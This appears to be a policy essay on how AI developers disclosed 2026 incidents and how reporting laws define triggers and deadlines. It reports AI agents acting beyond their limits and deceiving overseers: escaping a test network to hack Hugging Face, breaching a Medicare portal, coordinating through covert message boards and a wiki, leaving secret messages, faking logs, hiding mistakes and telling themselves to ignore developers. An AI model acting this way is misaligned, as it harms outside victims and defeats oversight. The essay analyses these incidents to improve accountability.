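The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could hack. The tests were supposed to stay on a closed network, and OpenAI did not yet know that the agents had left it. On 17 July, the company contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

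Two days later, a monitoring alert led OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity on their own research network. The staff found passwords and keys for Hugging Face among the files that the agents had collected. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July to cancel the credentials, Hugging Face answered that it had already done so, and OpenAI then realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. It publicly disclosed its role the next day.

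That was the fastest disclosure of the four, counted from the day the developer understood what had happened. OpenAI also had little to gain from silence by then, because its role was almost certain to come out. Hugging Face had already made the attack public, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence.

People at OpenAI had seen warning signs much earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that the company published with it on 26 August give three dates:

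- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an internal server as a message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to agents in a hacking test, which were using the message board, and advised that the test did not have to stop.
- On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the server, OpenAI opened a security incident. The leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board and did not see why it mattered that agents were communicating. The tests resumed on 7 July.

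The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July, two weeks after the on-call staff let the test continue. OpenAI conceded that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

This looks more like a failure to pass on information than concealment. Two groups of staff had noticed the agents' behaviour, but the people deciding what to do on 5 July didn't know what the others knew. Outsiders can't rule out other explanations, partly because OpenAI asked its outside investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026).

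OpenAI did promptly tell another company, JFrog, about a flaw in its software that the agents had exploited. It reported the flaw on 6 July, a day after opening the security incident. OpenAI also reported the Hugging Face break-in to the EU's AI Office. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that the AI Office judged this report insufficient and opened an investigation.

### The German wiki

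DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers, had received about 20 edits in ten years when AI agents began to fill it with posts. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) gives the timeline. The agents first wrote to the wiki on 24 May and eventually posted about 17,000 times, mostly to pass one another answers to their tasks. In June a moderator noticed the traffic and started deleting posts. On 21 June, someone using IP addresses on OpenAI's network in San Francisco browsed the site the way a person would. The agents stopped editing the next day.

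The public first heard about the wiki on 4 September, when researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective published a report on it. They had rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. The agents had posted under more than 3,700 names, including "OpenAIResearcher", and nearly all the edits came from Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI confirmed the episode on 5 September and acknowledged not having disclosed it.

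The visits of 21 June are circumstantial evidence, but their timing makes it likely that someone at OpenAI had found the wiki and stopped the posts. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had learned of the wiki weeks before the researchers published, and had kept it hidden while they dealt with the aftermath of Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* relays that report and adds the company's reply that its legal team had not discouraged an investigation, which does not settle whether or when the leaders knew.

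If the visitors were OpenAI staff, people at the company had seen agents leaving messages for one another on both the wiki and the internal server by the end of June. Someone who had received both reports would have had better grounds for stopping the tests before July. The wiki, unlike the internal server, had an edit history that outsiders could read.

### The Australian Medicare portal

Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, publishes health spending figures through a web portal. Early on 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got around the portal's blocks and retrieved both public and non-public information. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor".

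OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing its agents' past activity after the Hugging Face incident. Its security team had documented the breach internally by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI wrote to Services Australia 29 days later, on 10 September. The article draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

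The email disclosing the breach went to an address where members of the public can report security flaws. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian and others, describes the email as five paragraphs signed "Best". It said that an OpenAI model had "identified" a "security vulnerability", then stated that the model had used the flaw to read internal files. The email was not false, but a hurried reader could have taken it for a tip from a security researcher. Marles, who had met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, earlier in September, said that Altman had not mentioned the breach.

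Newspapers and politicians usually said that 84 days passed between the breach and the email. That figure combines the American date of the breach with the Australian date of the email. Using either country's dates for both events, the gap was 83 days.

#### Delay inside the Australian government

The email reached Services Australia at 2:42 a.m. on a Thursday. Staff checked the inbox once a day and opened the message on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours later. They began testing whether the flaw was real on Monday 14 September. On Tuesday they confirmed it and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency.

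The news reached the prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute only on 19 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then spoke to Altman and announced the breach on 24 September. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* (2026) quotes his complaint that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government.

The breach was announced 97 days after it happened. OpenAI's first known record of it came 54 days after the breach, and the company wrote to Services Australia 29 days later. Albanese's complaint was therefore fair, although the last 14 days of the delay passed inside his own government.

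Some of that delay was reasonable, because Services Australia could not know at first whether the email was genuine and had to fix the vulnerability before disclosing it. But OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence in its first message, and the agency did not contact the company for details until 22 September. A telephone call on 11 September might have settled in an hour what took the agency's analysts until the following Tuesday. The AI Safety Institute was among the last to hear, though it might be expected to understand such an incident best.

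The tabled messages also show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to, a motive familiar from Wuhan. This is not evidence that anyone wanted to hide the breach, since the government announced it five days after the prime minister's office found out. The worry may have hurried the announcement, because officials knew they did not control whether the breach became public.

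### Google's Gemini and three companies

In May, Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during a test of its cybersecurity skills run by Irregular, a security start-up. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), a report by the Associated Press, explains that the model got in with passwords and other credentials it had guessed or found in public. Google disclosed the hacks after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. According to Fischer and Presta, the company had waited nearly two months.

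A developer can keep an incident from the public and still treat the victims well, so the date Google told the three companies matters more than the date of the newspaper's question. Without knowing when Google told them, nobody can say whether it behaved better or worse than OpenAI did in Australia.

Sharing a contractor, Irregular, made it harder for AI developers to keep incidents quiet. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during testing. About a week later, Meta disclosed a similar break-in, and a spokesperson for Irregular linked it to the same problem in the test environment that Anthropic had described. Once one client had disclosed an incident, reporters could ask the others whether they had had one too. A contractor that works for several developers can therefore make all of their incidents more likely to come to light, even if it discloses nothing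 itself.

### The companies' explanations

OpenAI said it was slow to inform the affected agencies in Australia because it wanted to finish its investigation and then give them a detailed account. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, the company apologised for the unauthorised access and for its response, and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October, where the company conceded that it had botched its handling of the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

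The explanation is partly believable. OpenAI was searching through billions of agent runs, and it needed time to check whether the agent had touched patient records. But Services Australia only needed to know about the vulnerability in its portal to start repairing it, and OpenAI apparently knew about it by 12 August. The portal was still vulnerable in mid-September. In July, OpenAI had warned JFrog within a day about a vulnerability in software that OpenAI itself was using.

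OpenAI gave a different reason for the wiki. It had classed the episode as misalignment, meaning that a model acts in ways its developers did not intend, and it had historically treated misalignment as a research question. Researchers write up such findings in papers and in the documents that accompany a new model. OpenAI saw the wiki posts as further examples of behaviour it had already described. The Hugging Face break-in, by contrast, harmed the security of two companies, so it went through the usual procedure for security incidents.

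OpenAI also pointed out that neither it nor the rest of the industry had a standard for reporting misalignment that causes no security incident. In a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, the company wrote that it was "past time" to set one for incidents and not only for the general properties of models. The Next Web took this argument seriously, noting that although OpenAI had signed an EU code of practice with reporting deadlines for serious cases, a wiki full of agents' posts did not clearly fit any of the code's categories.

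If a model sometimes communicates through unauthorised channels, that is a property of the model. An incident is a specific event, such as its agents writing 17,000 posts on a particular person's website over four weeks. The distinction is useful because knowing about the property does not help the person who has to delete the posts. The lack of a standard can explain why nobody at OpenAI felt obliged to publish, but it is a weaker reason for leaving a website's owner to work out what was happening. In September, OpenAI was still notifying some of the parties its models had affected.

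Outsiders also can't easily tell which of the two explanations for the wiki is right, and both may be true of different people. Staff may have filed it under research and forgotten about it, which would make the filing system the problem. If Reuters is right that leaders knew and waited because of Hugging Face, the problem was a gatekeeper with a reason to wait.

Google's account of how Gemini got into the three companies does not explain why the public had to wait for a newspaper to ask.

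### OpenAI's disclosure process

On 16 September OpenAI introduced a voluntary process for reporting misalignment and published six incidents with it. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, describe how it works. Any employee can flag a suspected case. The safety and alignment teams review it and put it on one of three tracks:

| Track | Target for public report |
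|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving third parties | Longer |

OpenAI can issue a first notice before it finishes investigating. It can also hold back details for security or legal reasons, or to give others time to fix a flaw. If colleagues overrule an employee who thinks the company should disclose an incident, the employee can take the matter to senior leadership. OpenAI says it leans towards disclosure when it is unsure how much an incident matters.

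This process deals with what the public learns. OpenAI had separately promised, in its August technical report, an internal protocol for escalating misalignment. It would define which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who can stop a test or notify those affected. That protocol is aimed more directly at the failure before the Hugging Face incident, when the on-call staff's findings did not reach the leaders of the July response.

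The six incidents were mostly small. In some, models hid mistakes or invented data they could not find. In others, they uploaded files to public websites without asking, or left themselves instructions to ignore their developers' messages. One involved agents using the internal server as a message board, which OpenAI had already discussed at a security conference in August.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the six incidents as behaviour that the company had observed in the previous six months. Fried and Sabin date the earliest to October 2025, eleven months before publication. Both can be correct if OpenAI found the older incidents only when it searched its records. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery does not limit how long an incident can go undiscovered.

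Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company hoped the process would help inform shared standards and regulations. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, had argued before its release that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that expanding the law would be a more durable solution, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing deadlines that outsiders can hold it to. But it can change the deadlines at any time, and its own staff decide which track a case belongs on.

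### The process applied to the four cases

Suppose that the process had existed in May 2026, and that its clock starts when an employee flags a case.

It suits the wiki case best. If an employee had flagged the wiki on 21 June, the target date for publication would have been 29 June, or about 8 July if the case needed a minor investigation. The public would have heard roughly two months before the researchers published. But the reviewers could also have put the case on the track without a fixed target, reasoning that the wiki belonged to a third party. And if OpenAI's leaders did choose to wait, an overruled employee would have had to appeal to the same people who made that choice.

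In the Hugging Face case, a flag on 26 May would have set a target date of 3 June or 11 June, at least a month before the break-in. OpenAI would have had a good reason to withhold the details, because they included an unrepaired flaw in JFrog's software. The greater benefit would have been internal, because the safety and alignment teams would have had the case on file and could have told the leaders of the July response about the message board. All this depends on someone recognising the behaviour as worth flagging, and the staff who looked at it on 27 June did not even think the test had to stop. Once OpenAI knew about the break-in, it published within a day, so a target would not have made it faster.

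The Medicare breach would probably have come out no sooner under this process. On the quickest track, a report on a case flagged on 12 August would have been due on 20 August, but an investigation of a break-in at a foreign government agency would almost certainly be put on the slowest track. OpenAI's reason for the delay was that it wanted to finish investigating, which the slowest track allows. The targets also apply to public reports, whereas the Australian government complained mainly that nobody had told it privately. A first notice before the investigation ended would have met that complaint, but the process lets OpenAI decide whether to send one.

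On the day the process began, OpenAI had had the Medicare breach on record for five weeks, but left it out of the six incident reports. The omission was defensible, because Services Australia had confirmed the flaw only the day before, and an announcement might have led others to exploit it. Still, until Albanese announced the breach eight days later, readers of the reports saw a milder set of incidents than the company knew about.

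The process applies only to OpenAI, so it would not have affected Google. If Google had adopted the same rules, the Gemini case would also have gone on the slowest track, because three companies were hacked. The firm targets therefore mainly cover incidents that stay within the developer's own systems. They are weakest when an outsider has been harmed and could use the information to protect itself.

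That arrangement makes some sense, because cases with outside victims are more complicated and early publication can do damage. A separate, short deadline for telling the victim privately would make it less of a problem. OpenAI could have met such a deadline in Australia without publishing anything.

Later in September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with several US government websites and said it had found no evidence of a compromise. On the same day, the research laboratory Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. Outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had missed the attempt, was still investigating it, or had decided that a failed attack did not need a report.

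## Deciding what must be reported and by when

On 10 August 2026, California lawmakers held a hearing on the Hugging Face attack. The state's AI incident reporting law had been in effect since January. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. On the state's reading, OpenAI could have told nobody about the attack and still complied with the law.

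A narrow definition can therefore keep an incident from the authorities even if nobody lies or misses a deadline. Whether and when an incident is reported depends largely on how the law words the trigger for reporting and when the time allowed for reporting starts.

### Triggers and deadlines in current law

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident". The text of the law, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

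- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". This counts only outside tests designed to bring out such behaviour, and only if it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

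"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or evading control.

Under SB 53, only deception by a model can be reportable before anyone suffers harm. If a thief copied a model's weights, the developer would have to tell the state only if someone was hurt. According to the legal website FindLaw, the part of the law that protects employees defines "critical safety incident" more broadly than the reporting rules do, and includes thefts of weights that damage property.

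New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, adopts California's definition but shortens the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the clock can start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has.

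Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists four categories of reportable incident that closely match California's. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the 72-hour reporting period starts when the facts support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists reporting among the duties that begin on 1 January 2028, but its wording does not make clear whether that date applies to all of them.

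The EU's AI Act has two reporting duties. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, and Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Both use the Act's definition of a "serious incident", which DLA Piper (2025) quotes. It is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
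- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- "serious harm to property or the environment"

DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, which companies have criticised.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers to report "without undue delay" but doesn't specify a number of days. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models sets specific deadlines. Signing the code is voluntary, but the European Commission accepts it as a way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, lists the code's deadlines.

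| Rule | Trigger | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same definition as California | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Nearly the same | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident with a highly capable general-purpose model | Without undue delay |
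| EU code of practice | Serious incident, with cybersecurity breaches as a category of their own | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |

### Three incidents under these rules

The next table applies each rule to three of the 2026 incidents, as if all the laws had been in force. Apart from California's position on Hugging Face, the answers are interpretations, because no court has ruled on any of them.

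| Rule | Hugging Face | German wiki | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No, according to the state | No | Probably not |
| New York and Illinois | Probably not | No | Probably not |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Disputed | Probably not | Doubtful |
| EU code of practice | Probably yes, within 5 days | No clear category | Perhaps, within 5 days |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No | No | No |

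#### California's threshold

Nobody died or was injured in the Hugging Face attack, so it could only have been reportable as deception by a model. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. That is debatable, because the exclusion applies to tests designed to bring out deception, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking ability. Mission Local also reports that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception.

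The harder condition to meet is "materially increased catastrophic risk". A model that can break out of its test network and into another company has arguably met it, though one could also argue that an agent looking for the answers to a test is not close to causing 50 deaths. The developer makes this judgement first, and an official who wanted to challenge it would need evidence that only the developer has.

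A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the narrow rule, telling Mission Local that the purpose of SB 53 was not to collect a report on each cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is reasonable, since an emergency agency has little use for a report on every stolen password. But this was one of the first publicly known cases of AI models attacking another company by themselves, and a rule that leaves it out cannot give the state early warning of worse cases.

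Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said that none of the leading companies had met the law's thresholds when it passed, and that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". If a trigger almost never applies, a lack of reports is not evidence that companies are obeying the law.

The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois would have made no difference to these three incidents, because those laws copy California's trigger almost word for word.

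#### The dispute over EU law

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), other lawyers believe the Act's research exemption covers testing.

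KQED reports that the attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released. If Sol was already on the market, it is harder to treat the whole episode as research before release. An attack by an unreleased model alone would be easier to exclude from reporting, even though such a model may be more dangerous.

OpenAI has also signed the code of practice, whose obligations apply throughout a model's life, including before release. The code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so a report would have been due by 25 July, counting from the day OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. A lawyer could argue that the code only helps companies comply with the Act, so it adds no duty where the Act does not apply.

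The AI Office has not publicly settled the question. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) and Constantin. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The AI Office thus found that OpenAI had disclosed too little, not that it had missed a reporting deadline. The office could enforce these rules only from 2 August, after the attack, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

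Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki case. Hennis (2026) argues in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* that the case did not qualify as a serious incident, because nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and agents filling a dormant website with chatter did no serious harm to property. A day later, in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis wrote that OpenAI had reported it anyway and that a Commission spokesperson had confirmed this. Ten days after that, Euractiv wrote in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI had not reported it. Euractiv's version is more likely to be right because Euractiv questioned the Commission itself.

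Euractiv also reports that, according to independent security researchers, OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempted exploitation. It had filed no formal report. Euractiv infers that the company may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly.

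The Medicare breach probably falls below the Act's threshold too, because the portal kept working and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records. Under the code, it might count as a serious cybersecurity breach. If so, a report would have been due on 17 August, 24 days before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia. But the report would have gone to Brussels, and Services Australia might have learned nothing from it.

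### Harm or behaviour

All of these laws use harm as the main trigger for reporting, with good reason. The public cares most about deaths, injuries and damage. Harm is also easier to define than misbehaviour, and a trigger based on it produces few reports.

A harm trigger works poorly as a warning, however. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives early warning as the first purpose of incident reporting, but a report triggered by serious harm arrives after the harm is done. Whether a failure must be reported also depends heavily on luck. An agent that breaks into a hospital's server may find nothing, or it may delete the patient records. The developer would have to report only the second case, although its controls failed in the same way in both.

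Harm triggers also select the incidents that are hardest to hide, because victims may complain, sue or call a journalist. But a legal duty to report may be the only way for outsiders to learn of misbehaviour inside the developer's own network.

California's lawmakers considered a wider trigger but narrowed it to address opponents' concerns. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), one change limited some categories of critical safety incident to cases that "actually result in harm". Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack.

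The alternative is to make certain behaviour reportable whether or not it hurts anyone. Such a rule can easily become too vague. "Misaligned behaviour" could describe a break-in, but also a chatbot that flatters its users or invents a reference. A usable rule has to name the behaviour, such as an AI system using a password nobody had given it or turning off a monitoring system.

OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, has since proposed its own behaviour trigger for reporting. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company asked California in August to extend SB 53 to models in training or testing. Developers would have to report conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

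The word "could" makes the proposal much wider than current law, since nobody has to prove a loss. The Hugging Face attack would qualify, and so, probably, would the Medicare breach, in which the agent got around the portal's blocks and retrieved non-public information. The wiki incident would not qualify, because anyone could edit the wiki, so the agents bypassed no security and took nothing confidential. The message board that OpenAI's agents set up on an internal server would not qualify either, because it involved no third party. The proposal covers the incidents that had already caused OpenAI the most trouble, but leaves out early signs that, if reported, might have helped prevent the worst of them.

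### Facts or the developer's judgement

A reporting trigger can depend on an assessment, such as whether an event "materially increased catastrophic risk", or on something that a person could check in a log. Assessments are more flexible, which is useful because lawmakers can't list every way an AI system might fail, and a good-faith developer knows better than they do which odd events are alarming.

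But if reporting depends on the developer's assessment of how serious an event was, its managers and lawyers can justify not reporting. They can say the event was not serious enough, and nobody outside has the evidence to contradict them. They may even believe it, since people tend to find reasons for the conclusion that suits them. If the rule instead requires a report whenever an agent in a closed test connects to the internet, there is less to argue about, and an auditor who later finds the connection in the logs can show that a report was due.

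SB 53 requires the state's technology department to review each year how the law defines "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", the terms that determine which models and companies it covers. The department must favour definitions that outsiders can verify. The review does not include the definition of "critical safety incident".

But factual triggers go out of date, and companies can plan around them. If developers must report whenever a system exceeds its permissions, they have an incentive to write very broad permissions. Factual triggers can also miss the most important cases. In Wuhan, requiring a link to the seafood market excluded patients who had caught the virus elsewhere.

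A combination is safer. The rule can list facts that always require a report, such as these:

- an AI system reached a network that its operators had meant to close off
- it used credentials that nobody had issued to it
- it altered or deleted records of its own activity
- staff stopped a test or withdrew a model because of its behaviour

A general clause can then require a report on anything similarly serious. The list leaves less room for self-serving judgements about what to report, and the clause covers incidents that nobody foresaw when writing the list. The last item might make a manager hesitate to stop a test, so the report it requires should be brief and carry no penalty.

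### When the clock starts

A rule can require reports only of incidents that an AI system is confirmed to have caused, or also of those it is suspected of causing. Waiting for confirmation avoids false alarms, but it can take months, and the developer controls the pace. When Hubei required experts to confirm each case of unexplained pneumonia before a hospital could report it, reporting largely stopped.

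Under most of the newer rules, the reporting period can start before the company has proof. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the Article 73 period starts once the company knows of a possible serious incident and has established a causal link to its AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. In New York and Illinois, a reasonable belief is enough. California's law uses only the word "discovering", which a cautious lawyer could take to mean the end of the investigation.

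In the invented example of the engineer and the weekend logs, the report arrived on the fourteenth day. If her country's law had started a 72-hour clock once the facts supported a reasonable belief, the report would have been due on the first Thursday, a day before the planned release.

Whose knowledge starts the reporting period can matter more than how many hours it lasts. The table below applies two deadlines to the Hugging Face case from five possible starting points, assuming the reporting trigger covers agents that escape a test network. The break-in began on 11 July.

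| The clock starts when | Date | Due after 72 hours | Due after 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team sees agents reaching the internet | About 26 May | 29 May | 10 June |
| On-call staff trace an alert to the agents | 27 June | 30 June | 12 July |
| OpenAI opens a security incident | 5 July | 8 July | 20 July |
| OpenAI learns that its agents attacked Hugging Face | 20 July | 23 July | 4 August |
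| OpenAI publishes its technical report | 26 August | 29 August | 10 September |

If a 15-day deadline had started with the first sighting, a report would have been due a month before the break-in. With a 72-hour deadline that started when OpenAI understood the attack, it would have been due 12 days after the attack began. A report in June would not have stopped the agents by itself, but an official might have asked why the tests were continuing, and someone senior enough to answer would have had to see the question.

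Counting the reporting deadline from when the first employee notices something can be unfair to the company, because a large developer cannot know everything its engineers have seen. If the law punished a developer for every deadline missed this way, the developer might discourage staff from writing down what they notice.

New York's wording offers a compromise, because it depends on the facts the developer had learned rather than the conclusion it drew. It still leaves open whether an engineer's knowledge counts as the developer's. The state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the RAISE Act, and could settle this by counting the reporting period from when any employee or contractor whose work includes running or monitoring the system learns the facts. Developers would then have a reason to get those facts to the right people quickly. Contractors need to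 be included because some of the 2026 incidents happened in tests run by outside firms.

A reporting deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident can also give the company a reason to monitor less, so it has to be combined with an independent way of detecting incidents.

### First notices and later updates

Early deadlines are realistic only if a developer may report before it knows all the facts. In the Medicare case, a few lines naming the website, the date and the apparent flaw would have been enough for Services Australia to start repairs.

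Most of the rules let developers file a first report and complete or correct it later. SB 53 lets a developer amend its report, and Article 73 accepts an incomplete first report. The EU code has the most detailed schedule, with an initial report, updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Developers give the information they have and note what is missing. The final report must add an analysis of the causes and any related patterns, which may include data on near misses.

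The code still asks for a good deal in the initial report, including the chain of events, the available evidence and recommendations to the authorities. California's form is shorter, but it asks for the reasons why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. Before anyone can fill in that field, somebody has to make the legal argument that the event was reportable, and that job will probably go to a lawyer. A first notice could leave the question for later and ask only these things:

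1. What did the AI system do, in plain words?
2. When did it happen, and when did someone first notice?
3. Which outside people or organisations may be affected, and have they been told?
4. Is it still going on?
5. Whom can the recipient telephone at any hour?

Early notices will sometimes be wrong. They can cause needless alarm or point to the wrong culprit, and a company may treat its first vague message as the end of its duty. Requiring updates reduces both problems, as long as the developer can withdraw a mistaken report without embarrassment. The code also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal doubts whether that will hold in practice.

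### Statements that nothing happened

A rule can also require developers to send a statement every three months even if they have no incidents to report. Public health agencies call this zero reporting. If a developer sends nothing, officials can see that a statement is missing and ask about it.

Such a statement also means that concealing an incident requires a named executive to sign a sentence that he or she may know to be false. Without it, a manager can simply let the matter drop. SB 53 already prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, so a similar prohibition would fit easily into the law.

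California and New York already require something close to this, though for risk assessments rather than incidents. Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. In California the developer may choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York the state has to agree to it.

The statement could become a form that someone signs without reading. A company that has not looked for incidents also finds it easiest to sign a bare "no incidents". The statement should therefore describe the search as well as the result. For example, a developer could report that its monitors covered 60 percent of agent runs that quarter and that staff reviewed 40 alerts, none of which met the trigger. An official could then compare those figures with the previous quarter's and with those of other developers.

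### The risk of too many reports

The main objection to broad triggers is that they produce more reports than anyone can read. Sidhu and colleagues note that companies already struggle with this internally, because automated monitors raise many alerts and people have to check each one. An agency with a small staff would be worse off. Its staff could miss important reports among trivial ones, and developers might stop taking the duty seriously. Similarly, an increase in reports to China's channel for unexplained pneumonia in 2013 soon strained the laboratories.

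Tiered reporting is the usual answer. The more urgent an event is, the sooner and more fully the developer has to report it, while minor events go into a periodic log. The following scheme is one possibility:

| Tier | Event | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate danger | An AI system may be about to cause death or serious injury | Telephone call as soon as possible, and within 24 hours at most |
| Outside the developer's control | An AI system used an outside network, account or website that its task did not allow, or got around a block on one | Short notice within 72 hours, then updates every four weeks |
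| Inside the developer's control | An AI system broke a limit but affected nothing outside | One line in a log sent every three months |

Under this scheme, OpenAI would have had to file a notice by 29 May about the agents its team saw reaching the internet. If someone at OpenAI found the wiki on 21 June, a notice would have been due on 24 June, 72 days before the researchers published. The Medicare notice would have been due by 15 August at the latest, instead of 10 September. The message board would have been recorded in a log, unless it had already been reported in the notice about internet access.

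A small team could probably handle the number of notices. The Californian government, which has no reason to play the problem down, refers to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The true number is certainly higher, and better monitoring will uncover more cases, but a rule can limit the number of notices by treating related events as one. The EU code lets companies group similar incidents if they meet the deadline for the earliest one, so OpenAI could have reported the agents' 17,000 wiki posts in a single notice.

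The log would contain far more entries, but each would take the recipient little work. Every report of unexplained pneumonia in China called for samples and laboratory tests, whereas nobody has to investigate each line of a log. An analyst can look for sudden increases or for the same failure at several developers. The EU code already requires companies to consider near misses when they reassess their safety measures. Hennis points out that the term appears three times in the code and never in the Act. Under the code, companies therefore already have to track much of this information, and the log would mainly let someone else see it.

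Tiers give developers a new way to play down an incident, by putting it in a lower category. OpenAI's disclosure process has this weakness. Playing down an incident this way is harder if the tiers depend on observable facts, doubtful cases go in the higher tier, and the recipient can ask for the full record behind any log entry.

### Proposed reforms

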